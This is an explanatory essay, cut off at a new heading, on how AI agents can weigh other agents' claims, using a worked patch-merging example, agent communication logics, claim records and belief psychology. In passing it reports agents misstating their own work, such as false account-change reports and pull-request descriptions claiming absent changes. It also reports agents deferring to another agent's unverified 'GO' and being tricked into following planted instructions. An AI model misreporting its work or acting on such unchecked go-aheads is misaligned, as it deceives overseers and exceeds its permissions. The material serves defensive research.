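# How AI agents can assess another agent's claims before accepting them

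## What it takes to accept another agent's claim

AI agents are computer programs that work through a task over many steps with little human direction. The kind now entering offices and software projects runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the result, and plans again. Agents that can affect what the others do or know form a multi-agent system, where much of what an agent observes is text that another agent wrote. For example, one agent may report that a payment has been approved, and another must then decide whether to send the money.

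People have always had to decide when to accept each other's claims, because nobody can master every subject and everyone depends on what others tell them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may come to depend on AI agents that in turn rely on other agents.

A claim is a statement that one agent, the sender, presents as true to another, the receiver. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) uses a seashell to illustrate how telling differs from showing. If I show you the shell in my pocket, you believe in it because you see it, but if I only tell you it is there, your reason for believing me is that I said so. A coding agent that submits a patch (a change to a program) shows the receiver the changed lines, which the receiver can read and run, and also tells the receiver that those lines fix the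 fault.

### Understanding, believing and acting

A receiver can understand a message without accepting it. As Sperber and colleagues put it, "understanding is not believing". Accepting a claim means using it as a premise in one's own reasoning or action, which is also distinct from believing it. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter describes a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but reasons from his innocence in court. Her belief follows the evidence whether she likes it or not, but she chooses what to accept, and she may drop the assumption of innocence over lunch with friends. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another.

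Some philosophers deny that language models have beliefs. Marchal and colleagues leave the question open and define an agent's role in knowledge by what it does. The answer makes little difference to a receiver deciding about a patch. Its belief can be defined as the probability it gives to the claim, and its acceptance as what it then does.

The distinction shows up in the behaviour of current models. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used simulated users to argue with seven models, first about the answers to questions and then in a customer-support job where the rules allowed account changes only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke the rule, but some of those five readily gave up correct answers when a user pushed. Another model, Ministral 8B, reported account changes it had not made. The pressure came from users, so it is unclear how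 far the result carries over to messages from other agents.

An agent's statement that it agrees is also a poor guide to whether it has accepted a claim. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had language models discuss opinion questions. Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 percent for models told to be hostile. Yet in every line-up of models, the models' final choices matched their initial ones in over 90 percent of comparisons.

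### Tools, equals and strangers

How much a receiver knows about a sender depends on how they came to be talking. In the simplest arrangement, described in Microsoft's developer guide *Agents as tools*, one agent calls another "as if it were a regular function tool". The outer agent decides when to delegate and what to ask for. Usually one organisation runs both agents, so mistakes and missing information are a bigger concern than deceit. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks a booking agent, in plain prose, for a trip to Sydney next week without giving the departure city or cabin class. The booking agent fills in both with its usual assumptions, and a contractor ends up with a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with visibly empty fields would have prompted a question instead.

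Errors of this kind pass from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Agents can also work as equals, with none in charge. The AI developer Anthropic ran such a group for its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The 45 agents shared a forum, searched 15 open-source projects for security holes and reviewed each other's findings, while a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. In Anthropic's experience, agents use each other well as tools but struggle to treat each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own. Deliberately connected systems were still rare in the organisations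 that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, and coding tools were the main exception.

The best-studied way for models to work together as equals is multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran it mostly with three copies of an early ChatGPT model and two rounds. Debate reached 82 percent accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67 percent for a single copy and 69 percent for a majority vote. They remarked that the models were rather "agreeable". But several later evaluations, which Qian reviews, found no reliable advantage over one well-prompted model or over a vote among several independent answers. Debate has a separate use in oversight, where a judge hears competing arguments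 about an answer it could not check alone.

On an open network, the receiver may know nothing about the sender, and no common authority vouches for either of them. Reid and colleagues take distrust as the default there. Public communities of agents, such as Moltbook, already exist, and *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how a false claim can persist in such a community even after the agents that fabricated it have left. The fabricators plant the claim in messages and web articles, and honest agents accept it, remember it and republish it. The copies then look like evidence. An agent that passes on a falsehood may therefore be sincere. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that overstate their own skills, describing the overstatement as "a faithful report of a wrong self-belief".

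The draft specifications behind Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* use domain names and certificates to let an agent confirm which agent it is talking to. This is of limited help in assessing a claim, because an agent with a confirmed identity can still be wrong.

### Believing too easily and doubting too much

An agent receiving a claim can err by accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from false claims when no agent meant to deceive. They gave models misleading passages before asking them questions. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty passages typically lowered it by at most 6 points.

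An agent that never yields can never be corrected, so a receiver needs vigilance, the ability to use good information from others and reject bad information. Sperber and colleagues stress that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people are at ease among strangers because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. Trust, in this sense, is the receiver's estimate that a given sender is right and honest about a given kind of claim. *Under the Influence* (2026) draws on the same psychology in its study of language-model agents because influence from others can do good as well as harm.

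A test that counts only how often an agent yields cannot detect vigilance, because a wise agent and a stubborn one may both resist. Basta and colleagues therefore pushed each model towards the wrong answer where it had been right, and towards the right answer where it had been wrong. An agent that yields nine times in ten in both cases is easily swayed and cannot tell correction from manipulation. Of the seven models, only the two from the GPT-6 family made this distinction well. Telling the models to revise their answers only on checkable grounds mostly changed how readily they yielded, and it helped only one model tell correction from manipulation better.

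Anthropic reached much the same view from two experiments. In one, a listener hears from scouts, one of whom lies. In the other, a single member of a group holds the decisive fact. Being more sceptical of everyone helps against the liar but makes the group more likely to dismiss the lone member who is right. The models Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but they did not act on that knowledge unless prompted.

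### A patch and its price

Suppose the receiver maintains a shared program. A sender submits a patch and claims it fixes a security flaw. The receiver can merge the patch into the program or reject it. Merging a good patch is worth +2. Merging a bad one is worth -10, because the flaw stays open while everyone thinks it is fixed. Rejecting is worth 0.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Merging then has an expected value of

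2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 10/12, or about 0.83. Below that figure the receiver should not accept the claim without checking it (whether a check is worth its own cost is a further calculation). The same threshold in odds is 5 to 1, and this is simply the ratio between the two errors: 10 lost on a bad patch that gets in, 2 forgone on a good patch that stays out.

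A receiver that gives the claim a probability of 0.80 thinks it is probably true but should still reject the patch. If the receiver could merge the patch into a test copy instead, where a bad patch would lose only 1 and a good one would still gain 2, the threshold would drop to one in three, and 0.80 would be well above it. This illustrates Bratman's point that whether to accept a claim can depend on context even when the belief stays the same.

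Where does *p* come from? The receiver starts with some estimate before it reads the claim, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose half of all patches of this kind work, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and this sender announces a fix for 80 percent of its good patches and 20 percent of its bad ones, and otherwise admits that the flaw remains. When the sender announces a fix, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Merging then has an expected value of −0.4, so the receiver should reject the patch or check it first.

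A somewhat more careful sender would change the decision. If it announced a fix for only 10 percent of its bad patches, the ratio would be 8, the probability 0.89, and merging would be worth about +0.67. A sender that announces a fix every time has a ratio of 1, and the receiver learns nothing from its claim, however confident the wording.

Real figures for these quantities are hard to find. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description attached, from five coding agents. The description matched the code poorly in 1.7 percent of them, ranging from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. Among the faulty descriptions the researchers sorted by hand, the most common fault, at 45 percent, was claiming changes that were not in the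 code.

The score behind the 1.7 percent relies on rough signs, such as whether a description mentions tests when no test file changed, and it detected only 55 percent of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. More importantly, a description can match the code while the code fails to close the flaw. For both reasons, the figure does not show that the other 98 percent of such claims are true. Projects still accepted 28 percent of the badly described requests, compared with 80 percent of the rest.

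The example also assigns a value to each of the two errors. If half the patches are good, a receiver that merges everything loses 4 per patch on average, and one that merges whenever the original sender announces a fix loses 0.2. At these stakes, rejecting everything is safer than trusting this sender because it scores 0, but it gives up the value of the good patches. A receiver that could always tell good patches from bad would gain 1 per patch on average.

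The receiver can do better by assessing the claim in steps. It first records the claim and who made it, without yet treating it as true. It reads the message without being swayed by it and judges the claim separately from its wording, so that fluent or forceful language does not count as evidence. Then it estimates how reliable the sender is on this kind of claim, which gives the likelihood ratio, and checks the patch itself where that is worth the effort. If other agents have reported on the same patch, it combines their reports, allowing for those that merely repeat each other. If the reports still disagree, it needs a way to resolve the disagreement before it merges or rejects the patch.

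## Recording a claim and its sender without believing it

When a sender reports that its patch closes a security flaw, the receiver learns only that the sender said so, not that the flaw is closed. If the receiver writes "the patch closes the flaw" in its notes, the claim looks like something it found out for itself, and another agent that reads the note later has no reason to doubt it. The receiver can instead write "the sender says the patch closes the flaw", which stays true even if the patch doesn't work.

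Researchers worked on this distinction long before agents ran on language models. They began with what exactly one agent does when it informs another.

### Informing as a state of mind or as a commitment

Around 2000, companies and universities that wanted their agents to understand each other drew up a common message language through the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. FIPA (2000) defined each type of message by a precondition, which must hold of the sender, and an intended effect on the receiver. To "inform" a receiver of a proposition *q*, the sender must believe *q* and must not already believe that the receiver knows whether *q* is true. To "confirm" *q*, the sender must believe it and also believe that the receiver is uncertain about it. Either way, the intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe *q*. With B for "believes", U for "is uncertain about", ∧ for "and",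 and s and r for sender and receiver, the definition of "confirm" is:

precondition: Bₛ *q* ∧ Bₛ Uᵣ *q*

intended effect: Bᵣ *q*

A sender that submits a patch without prior discussion informs the receiver that the patch works. If the receiver has already expressed doubt, the sender confirms that it works.

The FIPA standard already separated receiving a claim from believing it, since the effect of a message is only what the sender intends. Under its rules, a receiver that gets either message may conclude that the sender believes *q* and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes *q* depends on "the receiver's trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender".

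FIPA also covered messages that one agent relays for another. Ordinarily, the relaying agent must itself believe the proposition before passing it on. In a weaker form, it reports only that the original sender wants the receiver to be told, so an agent that relays a patch report this way does not vouch for the patch. When a language-model agent relays a message, it is often unclear which form it is using, and this is one way errors spread along chains of agents.

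The precondition is a problem, though, because a receiver can hardly conclude from a message that the sender believes it if the sender may be lying. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody can check the precondition at all, because beliefs are private and a receiver cannot inspect the insides of an agent that someone else built. Singh thought that even complete knowledge of an agent's design would not establish what it believes, because no theory of belief picks out a single set of beliefs for a given design. A standard for agents from many builders needs rules that outsiders can test, and they cannot test a rule about beliefs. The objection applies at least as strongly to language models, which may not have beliefs at all.

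Singh instead treated informing as a public act. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they were thinking. In the same way, a sender that informs a receiver of *q* commits to the receiver that *q* is true and that it believes *q*, and commits to the whole group of agents that it has reason to know *q*. Having reason to know *q* means, roughly, that *q* holds in every situation similar to one in which the sender says it, so a lucky guess does not count.

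The sender in the running example announces a fix for 20 percent of its bad patches. If today's patch fails, the sender has broken its commitment to the truth of the claim, whatever it believed. If the patch works, the claim was true, but the sender's habit of announcing fixes for bad patches suggests that it did not have reason to know it was true.

Singh accepted that agents in an open system cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere. But the receiver can run the patch and see whether the sender kept its commitment to the truth. Commitments also need somebody to enforce them. Singh allowed that agents may break any commitment, and relied on further commitments to settle what happens then. An agent that exists for only one task has little to lose, so in practice the person or company that runs it would probably have to take on the commitment.

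### A logic with a separate place for trust

Neither account spells out how a receiver gets from "the sender said *q*" to "*q*". Liau (2003), in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems*, filled the gap with a logic that has three operators. Bᵣ *q* means that the receiver believes *q*. Iᵣₛ *q* means that the receiver has acquired the information *q* from the sender. Tᵣₛ *q* means that the receiver trusts the sender's judgement on whether *q* is true. The axiom that links them, as Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, restate it, is:

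(Bᵣ Iᵣₛ *q* ∧ Tᵣₛ *q*) → Bᵣ *q*

If the receiver believes that the sender has told it *q*, and trusts the sender on *q*, it believes *q*. Without that trust, the receiver can record the information without changing its beliefs about the patch.

The axiom starts from the receiver's belief that the sender told it *q*. This is a small but useful precaution, because a message can be forged or arrive under the wrong name. Liau's optional "ideal environment" assumption is that an agent has received information if and only if it believes it has.

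Separating reports from beliefs also lets a receiver store reports that contradict each other. If one agent says that the patch works and another says that it does not, the receiver can record both reports and keep its own beliefs consistent. But if it trusts both agents on this question, the axiom makes it believe a contradiction, which the logic forbids. The receiver must then stop trusting at least one of them on this question, and the logic does not determine which.

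The logic describes a single moment and assumes that the information from any one source is consistent, so it cannot represent an agent that reports a fix in the morning and withdraws the report in the afternoon. A practical record therefore needs to include the time of each claim.

The axiom also implies that if the receiver knows what the sender said and still does not believe it, then the receiver does not trust the sender on that point. The receiver's 0.80 for the patch is hard to call full belief, so under Liau's logic the receiver does not trust the sender. A sender whose word multiplies the odds by 4 is then treated the same as one whose word is worthless. Later logics add degrees of trust. Probabilities are more direct for a decision that weighs how bad each error would be, but the separation of information, belief and trust is still worth keeping.

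Liau's logic also does little to explain where trust comes from, as Dastani and colleagues point out. One of the few ways to derive trust in it is an optional axiom called transferability, under which a receiver who believes that some other agent trusts the sender on *q* also trusts the sender on *q*. This would be reckless among strangers, and the axiom does not even require the receiver to trust the agent in the middle. Dastani and colleagues propose a safer method, in which an agent asks a financial web service for an exchange rate the agent already knows. If the answer is right, the agent trusts the service on other financial questions, such as interest rates. Trust in this approach is specific to a topic, and Booth and Hunter's model of partial trust draws the limits more finely still.

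In *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025) label each belief with the data behind it and the data that the believer trusts. This separates the question of what to trust from the question of what follows from trusting it. They also stress that trusted data need not be trustworthy. Such labels are useful to a working agent because, if a source turns out to be bad, the agent can look up which beliefs had that source on their label.

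### A claim record for the patch

A program can store these ideas in a claim record. The record needs the claim's content and its sender, to keep "the sender says *q*" separate from "*q*". It also needs the basis, which is whatever reason the sender gives for knowing the claim, and a time, which allows for later corrections. The sender's stated confidence is recorded as one more thing the sender said. The record also includes the other claims this one depends on and a status, which is what the receiver has decided to do with the claim.

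For the patch, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Version 1 of the patch closes the flaw | The sender |
| Sender | The agent that submitted the patch | The receiver's identity check |
| Basis | The project's tests all passed | The sender |
| Time | 10:15 on 3 December 2026 | The receiver's clock |
| Stated confidence | "Certain" | The sender |
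| Dependencies | The project's tests can detect this flaw | The receiver, from the stated basis |
| Status | Probability 0.80; accepted for the test copy, not for the main program | The receiver |

The content includes the patch version because the sender may change the patch after the receiver has looked at it, and the claim does not apply to the new code.

The status has two parts because 0.80 is enough for the test copy but not for the main program. A single true-or-false field could not record this difference.

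The last column matters as much as the entries because much of the record, including the basis, is the sender's own word. A sender that never ran the tests can still write that they passed. The word "certain" carries no weight yet, and filling in the form does not make the claim more likely to be true. A receiver that gives extra credit for a complete form encourages senders to fill in every field, whether or not their claims are true.

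Recording a claim with its sender lets the receiver follow it up. For this reason, *From Signed Information to Belief* proposes a logic that keeps each piece of information together with its source. An agent that hears something from *b* may want to ask *b* where it came from, and then ask that source. By keeping track of everyone who passed the information on, the agent can judge whether all of them are reliable. If the sender only heard from another agent that the project's tests all passed, that claim needs its own record, with the other agent as the sender.

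### Withdrawing everything that rested on a bad claim

Suppose the receiver merges the patch into the test copy, and other work starts to depend on it. An agent that was writing an alternative fix stops, because the patch will probably be enough. Another agent drafts a release note that lists the flaw as fixed. A third reports, based on the build log, that the test copy builds without errors. Then somebody discovers that the project's tests never run the faulty code, so they would have passed even if the patch hadn't fixed the flaw.

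The receiver uses its record of dependencies to find every entry that rests on "the project's tests can detect this flaw" and checks whether each has any other support. The sender's claim has none, so the receiver marks it as unsupported. It then checks the entries that rested on the sender's claim in the same way, and continues until nothing more changes. The release note and the decision to stop work on the alternative fix both lose their support. The report about the build stays, because it rests on the build log.

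Computer scientists call this truth maintenance. Jon Doyle described a general program for it in 1979. The program stores a list of justifications with each belief, and a belief counts as held only while at least one of its justifications is valid. Despite the name, such a program only keeps beliefs consistent with the recorded reasons and cannot check whether those reasons are true.

Withdrawing a claim is different from concluding that it is false. Once the receiver knows that the tests would have passed either way, the sender's report is equally likely for good and bad patches. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1, and the probability that the patch works returns from 0.80 to its starting value of 0.50. At 0.50, keeping the patch in the test copy is still worth 2 × 0.50 − 1 × 0.50 = +0.50 on average, so the patch may as well stay there. But the agent that gave up on its alternative fix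 was relying on the 0.80 probability, and should probably resume work on that fix.

If agent A cites agent B for a claim and B cites A, each entry appears justified, and both can remain after the original evidence is gone. Agents that republish each other's claims can easily create this circular support by accident. A truth maintenance system has to trace support back to something outside the circle, such as a test result or a log.

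The method has limits that no program can remove. It can trace only recorded dependencies, and a language model may have relied on a message that it never mentions in its reasons. Changing a claim's status also does not undo actions already taken, such as sending out the release note. Finally, a language-model agent works from the text in its context. If the discredited report is still in the conversation or in a summary the agent made earlier, changing the report's status in a database will do little good unless the agent rebuilds its working notes from the record.

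### What agents record today

Protocols for language-model agents mostly record who sent a message and which job it belongs to. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, a message carries an identifier, a label for the side that wrote it, its content, and optional identifiers for the task and the wider conversation. Unlike FIPA messages, A2A messages have no label that distinguishes informing from asking or promising. They also have no dedicated fields for the evidence behind a statement, the claims it depends on or the sender's confidence in it, although developers can put all of these in a free-form metadata field. A2A also gives each task a status such as "completed", which is another claim for the requesting agent to assess.

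Keeping track of who wrote what takes care when several agents share a stream of messages. The draft rules of AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use, let each piece of a message carry a tag for the subagent that produced it. If a later piece has a different tag from the first, the receiving program must reject it. Otherwise, one agent's words would end up inside another's message, and nobody could tell afterwards. But the program must accept a piece with no tag, so reliable attribution depends on agents tagging their pieces completely and accurately.

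*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) goes much further towards a full claim record. It starts at the point where several agents' reports become one shared record. An ontology here is a formal vocabulary that fixes which fields exist and what values they can take. Three agents, each on a different language model, read the same security advisory and fill in five fields. For each field, an agent can give a definite value or answer "unknown" or "conflicting". One designated role merges the answers, and only that role may write to the shared record. The system logs every attempt to write. A program then tries every possible value for the unresolved fields. It authorises an action only if the policy gives the same action every time, and otherwise it abstains.

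In one of Shan and colleagues' cases, two agents reported that attackers had a confirmed way to exploit the flaw, and the third answered "unknown". A majority vote would record "confirmed", and the policy would order an immediate patch. The paper's rule is to record "conflicting" unless all the agents agree. Because the possible values lead to three different actions, the system abstains, which was the right answer for this case.

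They replayed 36 recorded cases, 12 of which called for abstention. Their rule abstained in all 12. Majority voting wrongly acted in one of them, and a rule by which the last report overwrites the others did so in two to four, depending only on the order of arrival. In the 24 cases where action was right, their rule acted in 17 and majority voting in 20. Compared with majority voting, their rule therefore avoided one wrong action but missed three more right ones. This is weak evidence for preferring it, though the trade would be worthwhile with stakes like those of the patch.

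When a language model had to apply the written policy to the record, it chose exactly the right action 24.2 percent of the time. Ordinary program code that applied the same policy scored 100 percent, which is expected because the right answers came from the policy. The model's low score is still a good reason to leave this last step to code.

Unlike a calculation of expected value, this approach does not weigh an unknown field's possible values by their probability. In the patch example, if the field "closes the flaw" is unknown, the policy gives "merge" for one value and "reject" for the other, so the system abstains. It would abstain even if the probability that the patch closes the flaw were 0.99, when merging would be worth +1.88 on average. Somebody still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to write "yes". The guarantee also assumes that the definite values are correct, so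 if all three agents confidently report the same falsehood, the system will act on it.

### What a signature proves

The sender field is useful only if the receiver can be sure who the sender is. Agents usually establish this with a digital signature. The sender signs the message with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate ties the public key to a name, such as the domain name of the company that runs the agent.

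A valid signature on the patch report therefore proves where the report came from. The receiver still has the same 0.80, because the signature would be just as valid if the patch were bad. (Had the receiver suspected a forgery, the signature would raise its estimate, but only back to what this sender's word is worth.)

Even proof of origin can mislead if someone has taken over the sender. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press's account on 23 April 2013, falsely reporting two explosions at the White House. Within two minutes the S&P 500 index of American shares had fallen by 0.95 percent, a loss of $136.5 billion, and some of the blame went to trading programs that act on the news automatically. A signature would not have helped if the hackers had also held the agency's key. With language-model agents, an attacker may not need the key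 at all, because an agent tricked into following a malicious instruction will sign the result itself.

Signatures are still useful afterwards because a sender cannot easily deny a claim it signed. The receiver can therefore attribute the commitments Singh described to a specific agent and add each success or failure to that agent's track record.

### "You are authorised"

Knowing who an agent is does not establish what it may do or what it may let others do. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* describes an assistant that has a financial report summarised and then asks an email agent to send out the highlights. The logs may show that one service called another, but they cannot show that anybody allowed the email agent to read the report. SiliconANGLE's guest column *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary logs can record a transaction but omit the instructions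 and inputs that led to it.

One remedy is to send the permission with the request, in a form the receiver can check. Okta, which sells identity software, describes such an arrangement in *The identity blind spot in multi-agent workflows*. An assistant that needs data from another agent first gets a temporary token from Okta. The token names the user, the assistant acting for that user, and the data the other agent may share. The other agent checks the token, shares only what it covers, and logs the request. Each agent gets only the permissions its task requires.

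Permission is a special kind of claim because the right person can make it true by saying so. If a program's owner signs a statement that the receiver may merge a patch, then the receiver may merge it unless the permission has expired or the owner has withdrawn it, although the signature can't make the patch work. In Singh's semantics, an agent that permits something commits itself to having the authority to do so. The receiver needs to check that authority.

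When a sender writes "you are authorised" or "the owner has approved this", it is making an ordinary claim about what someone else decided. It may be lying, or it may have misread a friendly reply as approval. Even if the request is urgent, the receiver should check with whoever can grant the permission and wait for an answer. It should use contact details it already has, since a dishonest sender could supply a false address.

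OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent paused over whether it was allowed to run code on another company's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents failing to distrust goals that other agents pass along. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents played an important role in making them defer to each other.

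For the patch, "the owner has approved the merge" belongs in a separate record, with the sender's name and the status "unchecked" until the owner replies. A real approval would allow the receiver to merge the patch but would not make it any better, so the probability is still 0.80 unless the owner has also tested it.

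## Whether an agent can understand a message without being influenced by it

A claim record keeps "the sender says the patch works" apart from "the patch works". This only helps if the receiver can read the sender's claim without starting to believe it. Descartes thought people could, because they first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. Psychologists have been testing the two views against each other since about 1990, and there is now some evidence on language models too.

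### Gilbert's interruption experiments

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the two views to two ways of running a library. Descartes's librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. Spinoza's librarian saves work by tagging only the fiction, so a novel nobody has read yet passes for nonfiction. Once both librarians have finished, they give the same answers about every book, so you can only find out which system a library uses by interrupting the librarian before then.

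In the first experiment, 35 students read made-up vocabulary, supposedly from the Hopi language, in sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone then sounded and the student had to press a button as fast as possible, which left less attention for the label. In a later test, the students correctly identified 55 percent of the true sentences without interruption and 58 percent with it. For false sentences, interruption reduced accuracy from 55 to 35 percent. Spinoza's view predicts this difference, because it holds that only false sentences need a tag.

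In a second experiment, 20 students watched video of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. Interruption lowered correct answers about the fake smiles from 65 to 35 percent but did not lower them for the real ones. Telling students that a smile was fake before they saw it made no difference, which Gilbert and colleagues took as a sign that people cannot simply decide to start from disbelief.

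The third experiment had no interruptions. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it. They correctly judged 83 percent of false statements they had not seen before, but only 76 percent of those they had speed-read some ten seconds earlier. Their accuracy was higher when they had judged the statement the first time instead of just reading it.

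These experiments were small. Each student in the Hopi study saw only two interrupted false sentences. The share of false sentences remembered as true rose from 21 to 33 percent, an increase just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

A follow-up study is closer to the situation of a receiving agent. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave people a report about a criminal defendant that included false details, marked as false, and asked them to recommend a sentence. People who had a distracting task while reading accepted the false details, in the sense used here, because they let those details affect the sentence they recommended.

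### Why the experiments may not generalise

Sperber and colleagues objected that nobody has a reason to care whether a made-up word means "star". Nothing follows if the sentence is false, so a reader has little reason to spend effort on the label. They also argued that the theory has a gap, because people who examine claims only when something seems wrong must already be vigilant to notice it. They suggested that two processes may start together when a message arrives. One works out what the message would mean for the listener if it were trustworthy, and the other assesses whether it is.

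Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the point about relevance. They showed 20 students faces with statements about each person. Some statements, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", tell you almost nothing if they are false, while others, such as "this person owns a television", tell you quite a lot. Interruption damaged students' memory that a statement was false only when its falsity was uninformative.

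In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues measured how quickly people recognised a related word straight after reading a statement. After reading that someone thinks things turn out for the best, people should recognise "optimist" faster if they believe the statement. They took 626 milliseconds on average when the statement was labelled "true", 721 when it was labelled "false", and 698 when they did not yet know which it was. If people believed every statement at first, response times for the unlabelled statements should have been similar to those for the true ones, but they were closer to those for the false ones.

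The effect of interruption also depends on what the reader already knows. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the interruption experiment with real-world statements. Some were obviously false ("Soft soap is edible"), and others were false in a way most people could not judge ("Toothpaste contains sulfur"). Interruption lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar falsehoods from 55 to 45 percent. On the obvious ones, accuracy fell from 83 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, people only had to judge the spelling of words, but false statements still interfered with their "yes" responses, which suggests they were checking the content without trying to.

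The claim "The patch closes the flaw" only partly meets these standards. Learning that it is false would be highly informative, because it would mean that the flaw is still open. But a receiver that has never seen this part of the program has no more background knowledge to check the claim against than the students had about toothpaste. Background knowledge protects a receiver best on subjects where the receiver least needs the sender's information.

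Guessing may also explain Gilbert's results. According to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?*, people who are unsure about a statement may lean towards one answer, which can distort the measure. If students who have forgotten a label guess "true" nine times in ten, and interruption lowers the share of labels they remember from 60 to 30 percent, their accuracy falls only from 96 to 93 percent on true sentences but from 64 to 37 percent on false ones. The scores would then fit Spinoza's account even though interruption had damaged memory for both labels equally.

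Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated this and included sentences that the students had never seen. When students wrongly claimed to know about these, they said "false" more often than "true" (8 percent against 3), which counts against a general habit of guessing "true". But people may guess differently about a half-remembered sentence than about a new one, because familiar statements tend to seem truer. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, controlled for guessing and found that distraction also weakened memory for the label "true". Under the Spinozan model, people never have to attach that label, so distraction should not have affected it.

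The Spinozan view still has defenders. In *Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that the mind believes claims by default, and that a separate mechanism for rejecting them developed later. This mechanism can check a claim's plausibility and source, but it takes effort, does not work under distraction, and tends to start only when people expect to disagree with what they hear. They therefore accept that people can be vigilant but think they often aren't. They point to decades of experiments in which merely repeating a statement made people rate it as truer. The effect appears even with statements people know to be false, including ones as implausible as "The Earth is a perfect square".

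Repetition clearly influences people. But giving a silly statement a slightly higher rating is far from believing it, and a Cartesian can accept that exposure slightly raises the probability people assign to a statement. The results of Hasson and colleagues do not fit the strong claim that people must believe whatever they understand. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that distracted readers of unfamiliar material are likely to rely on some of what they read, including parts that carried a warning.

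### Trust affects what a message means

The dispute so far has assumed that listeners settle what a message means before they judge it. Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, argues that judging the speaker also helps listeners work out what the speaker meant. In an example she takes from Sperber, Carol and John are at a party, and their babysitter normally leaves at midnight. Carol has secretly arranged for the sitter to stay until one. She is bored, and at half past eleven she tells John "It's late", hoping he will think they need to get home for the sitter. But John knows about the arrangement. If he assumes Carol is honest, he has to find some other sense in which it is late, such as the time of the last train. He understands her correctly only if he realises that she is trying to deceive him.

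The same thing can happen with the patch. Suppose the sender writes "all tests pass", and the receiver knows that one of the project's tests is broken and fails on every version. A trusting receiver will probably take the sender to mean all the tests that matter, and so replace a false claim with one that may be true before checking it. A warier receiver will take the words literally and notice that the claim cannot be true. This is one reason to record the sender's exact words along with the receiver's interpretation.

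A message can also present a claim as background. A sender that writes "Now that the patch has closed the flaw, please draft the release note" is asking for a note while treating the claim about the patch as something both sides already know. People usually go along with such assumptions to keep a conversation moving, which linguists call accommodation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use accommodation to explain why language models often fail to challenge users' false and harmful beliefs. They found that models, like people, are affected by whether a belief is the main point of a message or part of its background, how the user words it, and how reliable the source seems. Adding the phrase "wait a minute" made the models challenge false beliefs more often. Their work concerns users and not other agents, but requests between agents contain many such assumptions.

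### When a language model changes its answer

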